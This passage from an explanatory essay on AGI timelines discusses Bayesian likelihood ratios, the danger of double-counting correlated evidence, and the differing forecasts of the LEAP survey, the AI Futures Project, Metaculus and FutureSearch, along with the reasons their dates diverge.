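| After 2060, or never | 91.6% | 1% | 23% |

With these numbers, AI as capable as today's is about 18 times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 33%. That result depends most on the 1% in the last row, which is the chance that AI would get this good by 2026 and then need at least another 34 years to reach AGI. If that chance is 5% instead, the 33% drops to 17%. Changing the first-trial probability to 1 in 100 matters less, raising the 33% to 40% and the 17% to 27%.

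The disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2036 is therefore largely about how often fields stall after spectacular progress. Fusion is the obvious example, although fusion machines never helped design better ones.

### Which evidence is strong enough

High test scores alone can't justify a ratio of 16, because systems that excel at questions with clear answers could exist in 2026 whether AGI is five years away or fifty. The solutions to open problems are stronger evidence, since Todd and many others had expected a gap between solving hard exam questions and having new ideas. But this evidence could still mislead, as people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence.

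Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research deserves more weight, because it bears on how quickly the remaining work will get done. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has nearly doubled is the best such evidence, although researchers disagree about how much of the speedup AI caused.

The most convincing evidence would be AI that could take on unfamiliar jobs in many occupations and do them dependably for weeks, but there is little of that yet. Astra's low score on AutomationBench and the lack of any large effect on employment have likelihood ratios below 1. They also belong in the calculation, because counting only AI's successes makes the estimate too high.

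She can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. The 6% estimate already allows for growth in research and computation, and going from 2.6% to 6% is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If she starts from 6%, she can't cite record training runs as a further reason to expect AGI soon.

Multiplying likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence when results are related. Suppose a forecaster thinks that high FrontierMath scores, solutions to open problems and longer programming tasks are each three times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which raises a 6% probability that AGI is near to 63%. But the same models achieved all three results, so the evidence overlaps. Once she knows the FrontierMath score, the open problems might be only 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near, and once she knows both, the programming tasks might add a factor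 of only 1.2. The combined ratio is then 5.4, which raises the probability from 6% to 26%.

Expert opinion causes the same problem, because the experts have seen the same test scores. She can reasonably average her estimate with theirs, but she shouldn't multiply again as if their forecasts were new evidence.

### What forecasters expect now

The LEAP survey is the broadest of the current forecasts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

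Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the experts give it roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and they reach even odds in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. This treats the median answers as one person's beliefs, which is only approximately right. Moving from a 6% base rate to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about four. So the panel either gave the direct evidence far less weight than even odds by 2036 would require, or started from a lower base rate.

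The AI Futures Project expects much earlier dates. Its latest update, from 2026, forecasts when two milestones will arrive. The first is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading lab would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The second is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Davidson's definition of AGI but without his cost limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, puts his median date for the second milestone less than two and a half years after the update.

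His simplest calculation for the automated coder starts from his estimate that AI speeds up programming by a factor of 2 now and will speed it up by a factor of 20 at the milestone. Subtracting 1 from each, to leave only the part that AI adds, gives a rise from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months. The result is sensitive to the starting estimates, which rely partly on lab employees' impressions of how much AI helps them. A colleague thought the group's full model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

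Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and build up a track record, uses different criteria for general AI. Those in its main question include passing for a human in a long conversation and having the robotic skill to assemble a model car. Within a five-year period, the average forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five, but it moved later again during 2025, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026).

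FutureSearch compared 15 forecasts of when AGI will arrive, including Metaculus's, loosely defining AGI as machines that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several then moved later during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These swings reflect slightly badly on the forecasters, because a forecaster who can predict which way she'll revise her estimate should revise it now.

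A commentary in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the leading systems already counted as AGI, and some technology executives agreed by September. These claims don't contradict LEAP's date of 2050, because a system can be general in an ordinary sense of the word and still be unable to outperform a good professional in every office occupation.

### Why the dates differ

Different definitions explain part of the gap. An automated coder has to do only one occupation, while LEAP's AGI has to do every mainly non-physical one, and Metaculus's definition also requires a robot. LEAP also counts AGI as having arrived only once a majority of its panel agrees that it has, which could be years after the machine exists.

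The forecasts also rest on different political assumptions. The AI Futures Project's dates are based on AI developing as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. A forecaster who expects governments or labs to slow AI development should choose a later date, even if she accepts the rest of the model.

The LEAP forecasts are also somewhat dated. The survey closed in May, before AI's wave of solutions in mathematics and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Experts had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, but METR reported 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The panelists had already been raising their expectations. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, where credit cards rank 7 and electricity 8, superforecasters moved from 7.50 in mid-2025 to 7.89, and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. Panelists surveyed now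 would probably give earlier dates for AGI, though it is hard to say how much earlier.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether AI's help with its own research will speed up progress more than bottlenecks slow it down. The AI Futures Project builds that feedback into its model. Someone who expects AI to stay unreliable at messy work, or expects experiments and chips to slow progress, can accept every measurement in the model and still expect AGI decades later.

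### Keeping a wide spread of dates

Nobody has a good enough forecasting record to settle that disagreement. Todd's scoring covers 18 months, and few people who forecast AI decades ahead gave probabilities that anyone can now score. When well-informed people differ by twenty years or more, a forecaster needs a very good reason to be sure one group is right, so it makes sense to give each view some weight.

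Even people known for early dates spread their forecasts over many years. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. He put 28% on the current presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later. Reporting this as "AGI in 2030" would leave out most of his forecast.

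A forecaster can use a wide spread of possible dates to justify whichever one is convenient, or to avoid ever being wrong. She can make the spread testable by attaching nearer predictions to it, such as how well AI will do unfamiliar office work at the end of 2027, and saying in advance how far each result would move her dates. She can also put more weight on the years of the investment boom and still leave a long tail of later dates in case something essential is missing.
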